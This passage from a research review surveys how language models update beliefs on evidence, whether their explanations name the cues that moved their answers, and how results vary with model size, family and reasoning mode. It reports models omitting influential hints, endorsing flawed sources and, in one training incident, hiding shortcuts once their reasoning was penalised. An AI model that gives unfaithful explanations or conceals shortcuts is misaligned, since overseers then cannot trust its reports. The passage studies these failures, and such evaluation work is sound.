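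*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared the beliefs that models stated with beliefs inferred from the candidates they chose to test. The two agreed well, and both showed the models overreacting to new data. The paper's test for overreaction doesn't require a measure of how strong the data were. It relies on the fact that a rational agent's movement in beliefs should, on average, match its reduction in uncertainty. A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 has moved a long way without becoming more certain, though a single such episode could be bad luck. The agreement between stated beliefs and choices makes it unlikely that the overreaction in Igoe and colleagues' test is just a habit of writing exaggerated numbers, though the two studies used different tasks.

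Tests can also check whether a model's final probability follows from its own prior and likelihoods. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked people and two language models for a prior, the likelihoods of the evidence and a final probability for judgements about men and women, then calculated the final probability that each set of figures implied. Both models consistently answered below the implied probability, though their errors were smaller than people's typically were. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which scores how well a model's updates agree with its own likelihoods, uses the same idea. Such tests need no outside estimate of how strong the evidence is, but they measure consistency rather than good judgement, so a model could pass with absurd likelihoods if its final probability followed from them.

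## Whether the explanation names the evidence that moved the answer

After a model judges a hypothesis, a tester can ask it to explain its answer. The explanation is faithful if it names the evidence the answer depended on. A single reply shows which evidence the explanation cites, but not whether the answer depended on that evidence. To find that out, the tester has to know how the model would have answered if the evidence had been different.

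### Citing evidence and depending on it

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 that otters breed on the upper Lorrin, whatever evidence it is given. In one prompt, the survey found cub prints and the occasional angler has never seen a cub. The model answers "probably not, 0.30" and cites the angler. In a second prompt, the survey found no prints and the radio caller thought she saw a cub. The model gives the same answer and cites the survey.

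Both explanations accurately describe real evidence that supports the answer, and "probably not" is the correct answer to the second prompt. The fault appears only when the tester compares the two prompts. If the reports are independent, the warranted answers are 0.68 and 0.08, so reversing the survey should have changed the answer a lot. The model took its answer from its prior belief and then cited whichever evidence supported it.

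A model can also depend on evidence without citing it. For example, it may lower its answer because of the survey but attribute the answer to the otter's need for a large territory.

To measure faithfulness, a tester therefore needs some cases in which the evidence changed the answer and others in which it made no difference. Two rates summarise the results:

true positive rate = explanations that name the evidence ÷ all explanations, where the evidence changed the answer

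false positive rate = explanations that name the evidence ÷ all explanations, where the evidence made no difference

A faithful explainer has a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate. If the two rates are equal, a mention of the evidence gives the reader no information about whether that evidence changed the answer, even if both rates are 100%.

This method can give the wrong result when evidence is redundant. On some of Jain and Vedam's questions, either of two passages was enough for the answer. An explanation that cited one of them would count as a false positive, even though the answer depended on the pair.

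### Hints that change the answer

Many tests add a cause to the prompt to measure its effect. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint that named an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they asked it to explain its choice. The table gives the percentage of these explanations that mentioned the hint, according to a judge model that mostly agreed with human raters.

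| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, such as a professor's | 36.1 | 66.3 | 54 | 68 |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 8.6 | 14.1 | 26 | 54 |
| Code that seems to grade the reply | 2.8 | 14.4 | 14 | 4 |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 3.0 | 11.6 | 0 | 0 |

The models often left out the hint that had changed their answer, and how often they did so depended heavily on the kind of hint. In a separate run, Llama named the source in 21.2% of explanations when a Stanford professor gave the hint and 2.3% when a taxi driver did, although both hints had changed its answer. All four models are old, and the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini come from only 50 questions per hint.

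Asking directly about hints from outside the question raised Llama's rate for opinions to 59.4%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 54% to 42%. Alon and colleagues also tried to improve explanations without retraining the models. They estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer, then made the model attend more to the influential words as it wrote its explanation. This raised Llama's rate from 36.1% to 47.7% for opinions and from 3.0% to 10.0% for metadata.

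These are all true positive rates, because the test includes only questions on which the hint changed the answer. A model that mentioned every hint it saw would score 100%. The increases may therefore reflect more faithful explanations or just more frequent mentions of hints.

### Testing explanations by experiment

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured both rates. They treated an explanation as a prediction about what would happen if the prompt were different, and tested it by changing the prompt.

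Most of their prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. They sample 30 replies to each prompt, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, samples new replies each time and records how often the behaviour occurs. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to describe a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so with the inputs 10 and 2 it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies (87%). When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the mistake occurred in one reply out of 30. Showing the function without the surrounding code made almost no difference. The names had misled the model. Adding a comment that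 explained what the inputs did only reduced the error rate to 73%.

Each experiment yields a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are plausible because the agent had chosen each one to test.

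They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes or no to such claims about their own replies. They then tested the models on planted cues, which were not in the training data. In one test, a user describes a dispute from an internet forum, and the cue is the user's opinion on who was at fault. In the other, an exam question comes with a cue such as a professor's answer. The model sees a reply in which it agreed with the cue and must predict whether its answer would change without it. In half of the 300 cases in each test, the cue had changed the answer.

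The table gives false and true positive rates as percentages. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, made the same predictions from the same conversations.

| Predictor | Opinions: false positives | Opinions: true positives | Exam cues: false positives | Exam cues: true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 9 | 82 | 53 | 83 |
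| Opus 4.8, predicting Qwen3-8B | 12 | 67 | 10 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 0 | 11 | 1 | 45 |
| Opus 4.8, predicting Qwen3.5-397B | 3 | 32 | 3 | 62 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to nearly everything, so a test that looked only at true positives would have given it an almost perfect score. After training, it could tell quite well whether a user's opinion had mattered, but it still gave many false alarms on exam questions. The larger model rarely said a cue had mattered when it hadn't, before or after training, but it missed most of the real effects of opinions and more than half of the real effects of exam cues. Opus may have had an advantage on the exam questions, because the model's answer was more often correct where the cue had made no difference, so Opus could partly rely on solving the question itself.

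Explaining an answer was harder than predicting the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues trained other copies of the two models to describe the causes of their behaviour, then asked them why they had given each answer. A judge recorded whether each explanation attributed the answer to the cue.

| Explainer | Opinions: false positives | Opinions: true positives | Exam cues: false positives | Exam cues: true positives |
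|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82 | 84 | 58 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0 | 0 | 3 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 31 | 61 | 29 | 70 |

Qwen3-8B learned to cite the cue, but it did so about as often when the cue had made no difference. Among changed answers, its rate of citing the cue rose from 1% to 84%, which would have looked like a large gain in faithfulness if the study had measured only those answers. The larger model improved, but it also wrongly attributed its answer to the cue in about three cases out of ten. When asked to explain these answers, Opus attributed every verdict on the forum disputes to the user's opinion.

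Many of the trained models' explanations were specific and confidently worded but wrong. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of new edits, the weakest of these models improved, but the strongest, which had predicted well from the conversation alone, were misled.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has more information about its own reasons than an outsider does. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about one of the two, then repeated the experiment with data about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. They seem to have learned how such a model tends to behave, without gaining special access to their own workings. The question is still open because an earlier study by Belinda Li and colleagues found such an advantage for the same two models in a narrower test with hints.

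Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. Qwen3-8B, in reasoning mode, had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and in its reasoning it called the show a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies, so the show's position affected the choice far more than its popularity did.

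### Asking a model to change its own answer

A model can also choose the edit itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten Llama and Qwen models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and judge whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to try to change its own answer, and classified the new version. The edit is a kind of explanation because it points to the words the model treats as decisive. The researchers counted it as faithful if the answer changed.

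They also measured how human-like the edits were, using passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct answer:

human alignment = edits inside the marked passages ÷ all edits

One prompt asked the model to identify the main reasons for its answer before editing the text. This made the edits smaller and more human-like, but they changed the model's answer less often. Keeping the original classification and the edit in one conversation gave the highest rate of changed answers in 12 of 20 settings. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons made the models edit text that looks like evidence to people but had less influence on the answer. Human alignment and faithfulness did not always conflict, since larger models tended to do better on both.

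A changed answer is also limited evidence of what caused the original one. Suppose a model calls a review positive because it recognises the title of a popular film, then changes "delightful" to "dreadful" and calls the edited review negative. The edit was enough to change the answer, but the original answer did not depend on "delightful". To check this, a tester could delete the word and see whether the model still calls the review positive.

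### What internal states can add

The tests so far compare a model's input with its output. Researchers can also examine the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. These may contain information that the answer doesn't reflect.

Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, tested whether models react only to favourable wording by keeping the evidence word for word the same and changing the question. For example, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before a new programme began. This supports comparing the groups' later sixth-grade results, but does not show that their ninth-grade results can be compared. A model that reacts only to the favourable wording will treat the evidence as support in both cases. The model is marked correct on a pair of questions only if it judges both correctly.

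The researchers trained a simple classifier on 144 separate examples to predict the correct label from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, it got 21 of 49 pairs right. The model's own highest-scoring answers were right for four pairs, and a similar classifier trained only on the model's scores for the four possible answers got eight right. The internal-state classifiers for two other models got 21 and 18 pairs right. When the researchers removed the evidence from the prompt, the classifier for Qwen2.5 got no pairs right, so it was not relying on the question alone.

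The internal state therefore held more information than the answer scores about how the evidence bore on the question. A model that fails such a test may have encoded the relevant distinction without applying it. But Kong and Li point out that a classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes an answer.

Descriptions of a model's internal activity also don't necessarily reveal causes. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools that produce such descriptions and asked it to predict how edits would affect Gemma. It scored 0.81 with or without each tool, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

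### Whether the explanation uses a cause it omits

If an explanation leaves out a hint, the model may have ignored the hint or used it without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tried to distinguish these cases in small Qwen and Llama models. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. With this sentence, the three main models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but only 0.4–6.4% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert.

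In each pair of cues, one names a wrong option, X, and the other names a different wrong option, X′. In both versions, the model has to explain why it chose X. If the expert's opinion affects the explanation, switching the cue should change the probabilities of the explanation's first word. Eftekharizadeh then edited the model's internal states to see whether removing information about the cue had a similar effect.

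The main test first looks for a direction in the internal states, meaning a pattern of activity that distinguishes one cue from another. The directions fitted very well, accounting for 94–97% of the variation between paired cues in the three models. The next step is to erase the pattern and measure the change in the explanation. Two controls repeat the procedure with other directions:

- a random direction with the same overall statistics as the model's activity
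- a direction fitted in the same way as the real one, but after scrambling the labels that record which option each cue named

The second control matters because the fitting procedure might find a direction that affects the explanation for reasons unrelated to the cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the real direction had only 0.28% of the effect of actually switching the cue, though this was consistently larger than the effect of erasing the random direction. However, the scrambled direction produced 61–76% as much change as the real one, and the rules fixed before the final test required this share to be reliably below 50%. With only the random control, the result would have looked like evidence that the explanation used the cue.

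Another method copied the model's activity while it was answering into the model while it was explaining. The explanation changed by almost the same amount whether the copied activity came from a prompt with the original cue or the alternative one (0.194 and 0.189 on the paper's scale). The change therefore came from the copying and had little to do with which option the expert had named.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the main test on one kind of edit. But the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, so their larger effect may have come from their size alone.

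Eftekharizadeh also says the design cannot separate the effect of which option the expert named from the effect of whether the expert agrees with the answer. The model always explains answer X, so switching the cue from X to X′ changes both. Comparing two cues that both disagree with the answer, X′ and a third wrong option, would keep the disagreement constant and change only the option named.

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the usual internal evidence did not establish that the explanations used the cue. They may still have used it, because the tests covered only particular places in small models and information could have reached the explanation by another route.

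### When the evidence conflicts with what the model knows

A faithful explanation can still omit something the reader needs. If a model answers from a document that it has reason to think is wrong, "according to the document" correctly names the source of the answer but leaves out the reason to doubt the document.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* measured how often five models pointed out a conflict between a document and their own knowledge. The models were given questions that all five had answered correctly at least 80% of the time on their own, along with a document that argued for a believable wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test that also drew on two older datasets, the models had to justify their answers in a few sentences. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict.

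Models that pointed out the conflict between the document and their original answer were much more likely to keep that answer. The most common failure was to adopt the document's answer without comment. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B sometimes noted the conflict and adopted the document's answer anyway. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification. Since chat services often hide the reasoning, many users would never see that the model had noticed a problem. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the conflict more often in the justification than in its reasoning.

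In a second test, the models carried out realistic tasks based on the documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. They flagged nearly all the conflicts when the document was least plausible, but only about a quarter when it was most plausible. They therefore warned users least often about the errors that users were least likely to notice. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Sonnet 5 more often refused. The models themselves supplied the plausibility ratings. They also occasionally reported a conflict with a correct document, so a warning does not prove that the model had detected a real error.

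Training can also change how much a model discloses without changing its behaviour to match. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the mentions would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

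### Explaining a person's decision

Researchers also use language models to explain people's choices. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers often give the models too much credit for this. Predicting a choice, offering a plausible reason for it and explaining it are three different achievements. One program could predict choices accurately from statistical patterns, and another could attach a convincing reason to each prediction, without either identifying why people chose as they did. Wang argues that most current evidence cannot rule this out.

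Suppose a model predicts that people will refuse a gamble because they fear losses. They might instead refuse because they dislike risk in general or because they compared the average winnings. To distinguish these accounts, a researcher could describe the same outcomes as gains rather than losses and see whether people's choices change as the fear of losses would predict. Wang's standard for calling an account an explanation requires researchers to state what the account is meant to identify, rule out systems that merely supply reasons, use evidence suited to the claim, and limit their conclusion to the setting they tested.

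An accurate prediction with a plausible reason is not enough to explain a choice because, as the gamble shows, several reasons can fit the same choices. But an account that correctly predicts how choices will change when the researcher alters the suspected cause has passed a test that its rivals might fail, and Wang accepts such predictions as evidence. Wang's argument therefore applies only to predictions that every rival account would also make. Wang interprets existing research and adds no new experiment, so "not yet" could stop being true as better tests appear.

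Another objection is that people's explanations are unreliable too. Wang cites an experiment in which people gave reasons for their choices after the researchers had secretly switched the outcomes. Wang replies that psychologists already treat such reports as data that need checking, and should treat a model's reasons the same way. Wang's position is consistent, but it means many everyday human explanations would fail the standard.

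Much of the argument also applies to models that explain their own answers. Tests of these models must also rule out a system that merely supplies reasons, and the comparison between Qwen and Llama is one such test. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a model could succeed at predicting itself without special knowledge of its own reasons.

A model could faithfully report how it predicted that someone would refuse a gamble and still be wrong about why they refused. Wang's distinction between a model's reasoning and a person's does not apply when a model explains its own answer, because the only reasoning to explain is the model's. The tester can also run the model again with the evidence reversed, which is impossible with a decision a person has already made.

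How much faithfulness matters also depends on what the user wants to know. A user who asks whether otters breed on the Lorrin can check the survey that the model cites, even if something else produced the answer. But to predict the model's answer about the next river, the user needs to know whether the survey affected this one.

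## How results vary with model family, size and reasoning mode

Many results so far come from only a few models. A failure in one of them may be common to all language models, or it may come from the developer's training methods, the model's size or age, or the setting in which it ran. Separating these causes requires comparisons that change only one of them, and few studies do this.

### What a fair comparison needs

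A comparison between models should use the same prompts, answer format and parser for all of them. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* does this for four models. The models answer with a number from 0 to 100, and a single text pattern extracts the number from every reply. Each model also answers every question five times, which shows how much its answers vary from run to run.

The amount of reasoning is harder to equalise across models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares each of five models with itself, changing only the reasoning setting, but the available settings differ between developers. OpenAI's lowest setting was "none", while Gemini 3 Flash's was "minimal", which still allowed a little reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no "minimal" setting. The paper therefore reports how much reasoning text each family produced on average.

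Switching off reasoning mode may not stop a model from reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), six models often still wrote out inferences before answering with the mode off, especially when a question was open-ended. A test that asks for explanations could therefore underestimate the effect of reasoning mode, because the model reasons in both conditions.

Results also depend on whether a model answers related questions together or separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, checked whether models' probabilities obeyed basic rules, such as that the probabilities of two outcomes that can't both happen must not sum to more than 1. When three models answered the questions in separate conversations, they broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the models answered them in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro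 broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30. A tester comparing two models should therefore use the same arrangement for both.

A test can separate the effect of model family from that of size only if it includes several sizes from each family. It can separate either effect from that of release date only if the models were released at about the same time. Most tests of commercial models include only one or two from each developer, so they can show that the models differ but not why.

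### Larger models are more coherent

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest study of model size. It introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which compares a model's updates with its own estimates of how likely the evidence is. It tested five families of models that had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Because these models could not simply be asked for probabilities, the study calculated the probability each one gave to particular words.

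In one example, the hypotheses are names that could complete "My favourite author is", and the evidence is a phrase that could complete "I prefer reading", such as "subtle irony". For two authors, A and B, the researchers calculate

expected update = log [P(evidence, given A) ÷ P(evidence, given B)]

observed update = log [P(A) ÷ P(B), after the evidence] − log [P(A) ÷ P(B), before it]

Bayes' theorem requires the observed and expected updates to be equal. The coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and earlier conversation. The gradient in the table is the average change in the observed update for each unit of expected update, so it should be 1. Size is in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

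| Family | Sizes | Coefficient | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 |

The coefficient rose with model size in every family, except that it was lower for the largest GPT-2 model than for the second largest. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.906. Models that did better on standard benchmarks also tended to have higher coefficients, and this correlation was significant for four of the six benchmarks.

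Scores depended on more than size. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored higher than Pythia with 12 billion, and Llama 3 with 1.24 billion scored higher than GPT-2 with 1.61 billion. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Pythia from 2023, while the other three families appeared in 2024, so newer training methods may have helped. But Falcon 3 scored barely higher than Pythia at a similar size, so age does not explain all of the remaining difference.

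A model can have a high coefficient and still make updates of the wrong size. One that always moved exactly half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. The gradient does measure the size of updates, and it shows that every model in the table moved less than half as far as its own likelihoods required. In the biology test by Igoe and colleagues, by contrast, models moved too far. The difference may come partly from the measure, because when the evidence is a long phrase, small differences in the probability of each word can add up to a very large expected update. This would fit with another result from Imran and colleagues, that the gradient was lower for less probable evidence.

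### Larger models are not always closer to people

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* found no such steady improvement with size. The paper uses 144 statements of the form "if A, then B" that people had rated in an earlier psychological experiment. The statements vary in how probable B is given A, and in whether A supports B, counts against it or is irrelevant. In "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", B is probable, but the statement sounds odd because socks have nothing to do with televisions.

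The paper tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all trained to follow instructions. The table gives the results for plain prompts, with ratings rescaled to −0.5 to 0.5. The effect of probability is the rise in a rating as the probability of B given A goes from 0 to 1. The effect of support is the difference in ratings between the supporting and irrelevant conditions.

| Rater | Effect of probability | Effect of support | Average rating of supporting statements |
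|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Llama 70B | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| People | – | – | 0.19 |

Size had opposite effects on reliance on probability in the two families. The larger Llama relied on probability much more than the smaller one and almost ignored relevance. The larger Qwen relied on probability less overall than the smaller one, but its ratings rose more steeply with probability when the condition was relevant than when it was not. In people's ratings, too, the effect of probability depended on relevance. Qwen 72B came closest to people's average ratings, but the smaller Qwen came closer to the way people combined the two factors.

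The prompt mattered as much as model size. Three worked examples raised the effect of support on Llama 70B from 0.01 to 0.19, and step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.31. A tester who used only the plain prompt would have wrongly concluded that the model could not take relevance into account.

These findings are compatible with the coherence study because the two studies use different standards to judge models. Bayes' theorem gives no reason to lower the rating of the statement about Mark's socks if the television is very likely to work. A model that rated statements purely by probability, as Llama 70B nearly did, would therefore be coherent but unlike people. The coherence study also measured changes after new evidence, which the ratings don't measure.

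The two studies also measured probability differently, one using the probabilities that models gave to words and the other using the numbers they wrote in their answers. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* compared a similar pair of measures in its four models and found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.19, so a model could improve on one measure without improving on the other.

Results for instruction-trained models are also mixed. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models were better at accumulating evidence over several turns. But in the coin experiment by Li and colleagues, larger models, with up to 397 billion parameters, were no better than small ones at weighing a record of tosses unless they reasoned in writing.

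### Evidence that is missing, vague or contradictory

Most comparisons between developers use evidence that clearly points one way, but Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, also tested evidence that does not settle the question. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, giving them a passage that stated the position. They then removed the passage, rewrote it so that the position was unclear, or added a second passage that contradicted the first. Three judge models from other developers scored whether each reply was accurate, neutral and suitably certain.

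In the German results, the average score was 97% with the clear passage and stayed within one point of that when the researchers added irrelevant passages or replaced the party's position with that of an ideological opponent. All three models therefore tended to report the position given in the passage, even when the passage misrepresented the party. Scores fell to 86% with no passage, 85% with a vague one and 80% with contradictory ones.

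When given no evidence, GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time and got a perfect score. Claude scored 83% and Qwen 74% because, although they usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing, they sometimes then answered from memory. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's actual position 93% of the time, and Qwen's did 79% of the time.

Whether this is a fault depends on how one reads the instructions. The prompt told the models to say so if the passage did not contain the answer, but it did not forbid them to use other knowledge. A voter might prefer a correct answer with a warning to no answer. But using other knowledge would spoil a test of whether models reason from the evidence they are given.

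When passages in the German data contradicted each other, GPT and Qwen often adopted the position in the first one, while Claude mentioned both positions but described neither fully. The first passage also tended to match the party's real position, so this preference in GPT and Qwen may have come from the order of the passages or from what the models had learned in training. Swapping the passages would have separated these explanations. The preference did not appear in the Dutch data, so it may not be a general trait of either model.

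On the overall German score, Claude got 91.8% and GPT got 91.3%. Claude's scores varied less between conditions, with a standard deviation of 6 points compared with 13 for GPT. These differences may be specific to the models tested rather than typical of their families, since the study tested only one model from each developer, ran each question once per model, and set reasoning to low. Nobody checked the judges' scores by hand.

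*Choosing a Side is not Enough* also found GPT-5.4 the most open about problems with the evidence. In its multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4 pointed out conflicts between a document and its own knowledge more often than the four other models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their original answers most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek. Both studies tested the same GPT model, so their results support a claim about GPT-5.4 but not about OpenAI's models in general.

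### Causal judgements and the human comparison

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 university students on eleven questions about cause and effect. Each question involves two independent causes that can produce the same effect. For example, burnt toast and a failing battery can both set off a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds and you learn that the toast burnt, a failing battery becomes less likely, because the toast already accounts for the noise. Psychologists call this explaining away, and the study measures it as

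explaining away = P(battery failing, given the alarm and no burnt toast) − P(battery failing, given the alarm and burnt toast)

People scored about 0.1, and most models scored much higher. But the questions do not state how strong the causes are, so there is no single correct score. Dettki and colleagues describe each set of answers with a model in which the effect can also come from something the prompt does not mention. When both causes are present,

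P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)

Here *b* is the chance that an unmentioned cause produces the effect, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the two stated causes. If a cause is absent, the formula omits its bracket.

Suppose each cause is present half the time. Someone who thinks the stated causes always set off the alarm and nothing else does (*m* = 1, *b* = 0) should score 0.5. Someone who thinks each cause, when present, works half the time and something else sets off the alarm with a chance of 0.4 should score only about 0.09. Weak explaining away can be reasonable, then, if a person expects unmentioned causes, and the students' answers suggest a greater allowance for such causes than most models' answers do.

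People also tended to let information about one cause change their view of the other even when they knew nothing about the effect. This error is harder to excuse because they had read that the causes were independent. Most of the models avoided it, but it became more common when the prompt contained irrelevant text.

Asking the models to reason step by step generally brought the less human-like ones closer to people's ranking of the probabilities, with correlations reaching about 0.85. It also made many models more consistent. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave much steadier answers when asked to reason step by step, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was steady either way. But Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before answering by default, so its "direct" answers may also have benefited from reasoning. The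 study covers only one causal structure, and the students did not see the versions with irrelevant text or invented names.

### Whether reasoning mode matters more than family

The best direct evidence on reasoning mode comes from Filbry and colleagues, who ran the same models with reasoning on and off. In one task, a model has to classify an invented protein as one of eight types. It receives the prior probability of each type, the formulas that link types to experimental results, and up to six results. The researchers compared its probabilities with the exact answer:

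divergence = sum over all types of [correct probability × log (correct probability ÷ model's probability)]

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Without reasoning, all five models, from three developers, diverged widely after a few experiments. They ended up giving the true type a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner who also chose the experiments did. Three of the models, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-35B, had an optional reasoning mode. With it on, their divergence fell nearly to zero, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the ideal reasoner.

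A harder version of the task had no exact formula and needed a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but without code execution it sometimes made up the output. With access to Python, it wrote and ran the simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. Tool access can therefore make a large difference between models with the same reasoning setting.

Reasoning often helped in other tests too. In the test by Sadhu and colleagues, it cut Qwen3-32B's bias against counter-evidence almost to zero. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) found that it helped both Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 track facts that changed over a long text, with a larger gain on questions that combined several facts than on questions that only required counting.

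By comparison, models from different developers can differ very little under the same conditions. Igoe and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol identical prompts, a high reasoning setting and the same limit of 24,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the two models ranked hypotheses almost equally well. Written reasoning is also not always necessary. In the same study, Qwen3 at first made better forecasts with reasoning than without it, but the advantage disappeared after the model was trained on similar forecasts.

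Reasoning helps less when a model has to judge whether evidence deserves trust. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave estimates. One source disagreed with the rest and supported its estimate with either valid or impossible statistics. In one case, it reported a customer retention rate from 2,400 customers with a margin so narrow that the whole range covered 0.06 percentage points. For a rate of 75%, the range should be about 3.5 points wide. The researchers measured the source's influence as

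influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (dissenting estimate − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 means that it followed the dissenter.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
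| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The models differed greatly in how far they followed the dissenter, even among Anthropic's three. But no model discounted the impossible statistics by more than 0.10, so this failure held across four families. When given only the retention claim to review, each model identified the impossible range at least 95% of the time, so the models had the necessary knowledge.

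Written reasoning did not reliably lead the models to use this knowledge in their decisions. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible range in about 15% of its reasoning traces, and in 65% of those it endorsed the source anyway. A checklist that named the exact flaws to look for reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Opus by 0.39, but also that of valid ones by 0.18. The same checklist increased the influence of both on Qwen.

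Reasoning mode therefore seems to matter more than family when the prompt contains everything needed to calculate the answer, as in the tests with coins and invented proteins. We have less reason to expect this when the model must judge a source's quality, since the small models that followed a hint attributed to a dog were in reasoning mode. A better test would run several families with and without reasoning, on evidence that varies in quality as well as in whether it supports the hypothesis.

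### Results for the newest models

Every comparison needs a date because developers release new models so often. The table lists the main studies in this section that tested more than one model, with some of the models they tested.

| Study | Date | Models include |
|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | July 2025 | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 |
| Dettki and colleagues | February 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* | March 2026 | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 |
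| Pradhan and Goley | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 |
| Peters and colleagues | July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 |
| Filbry and colleagues | October 2026 | Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 |
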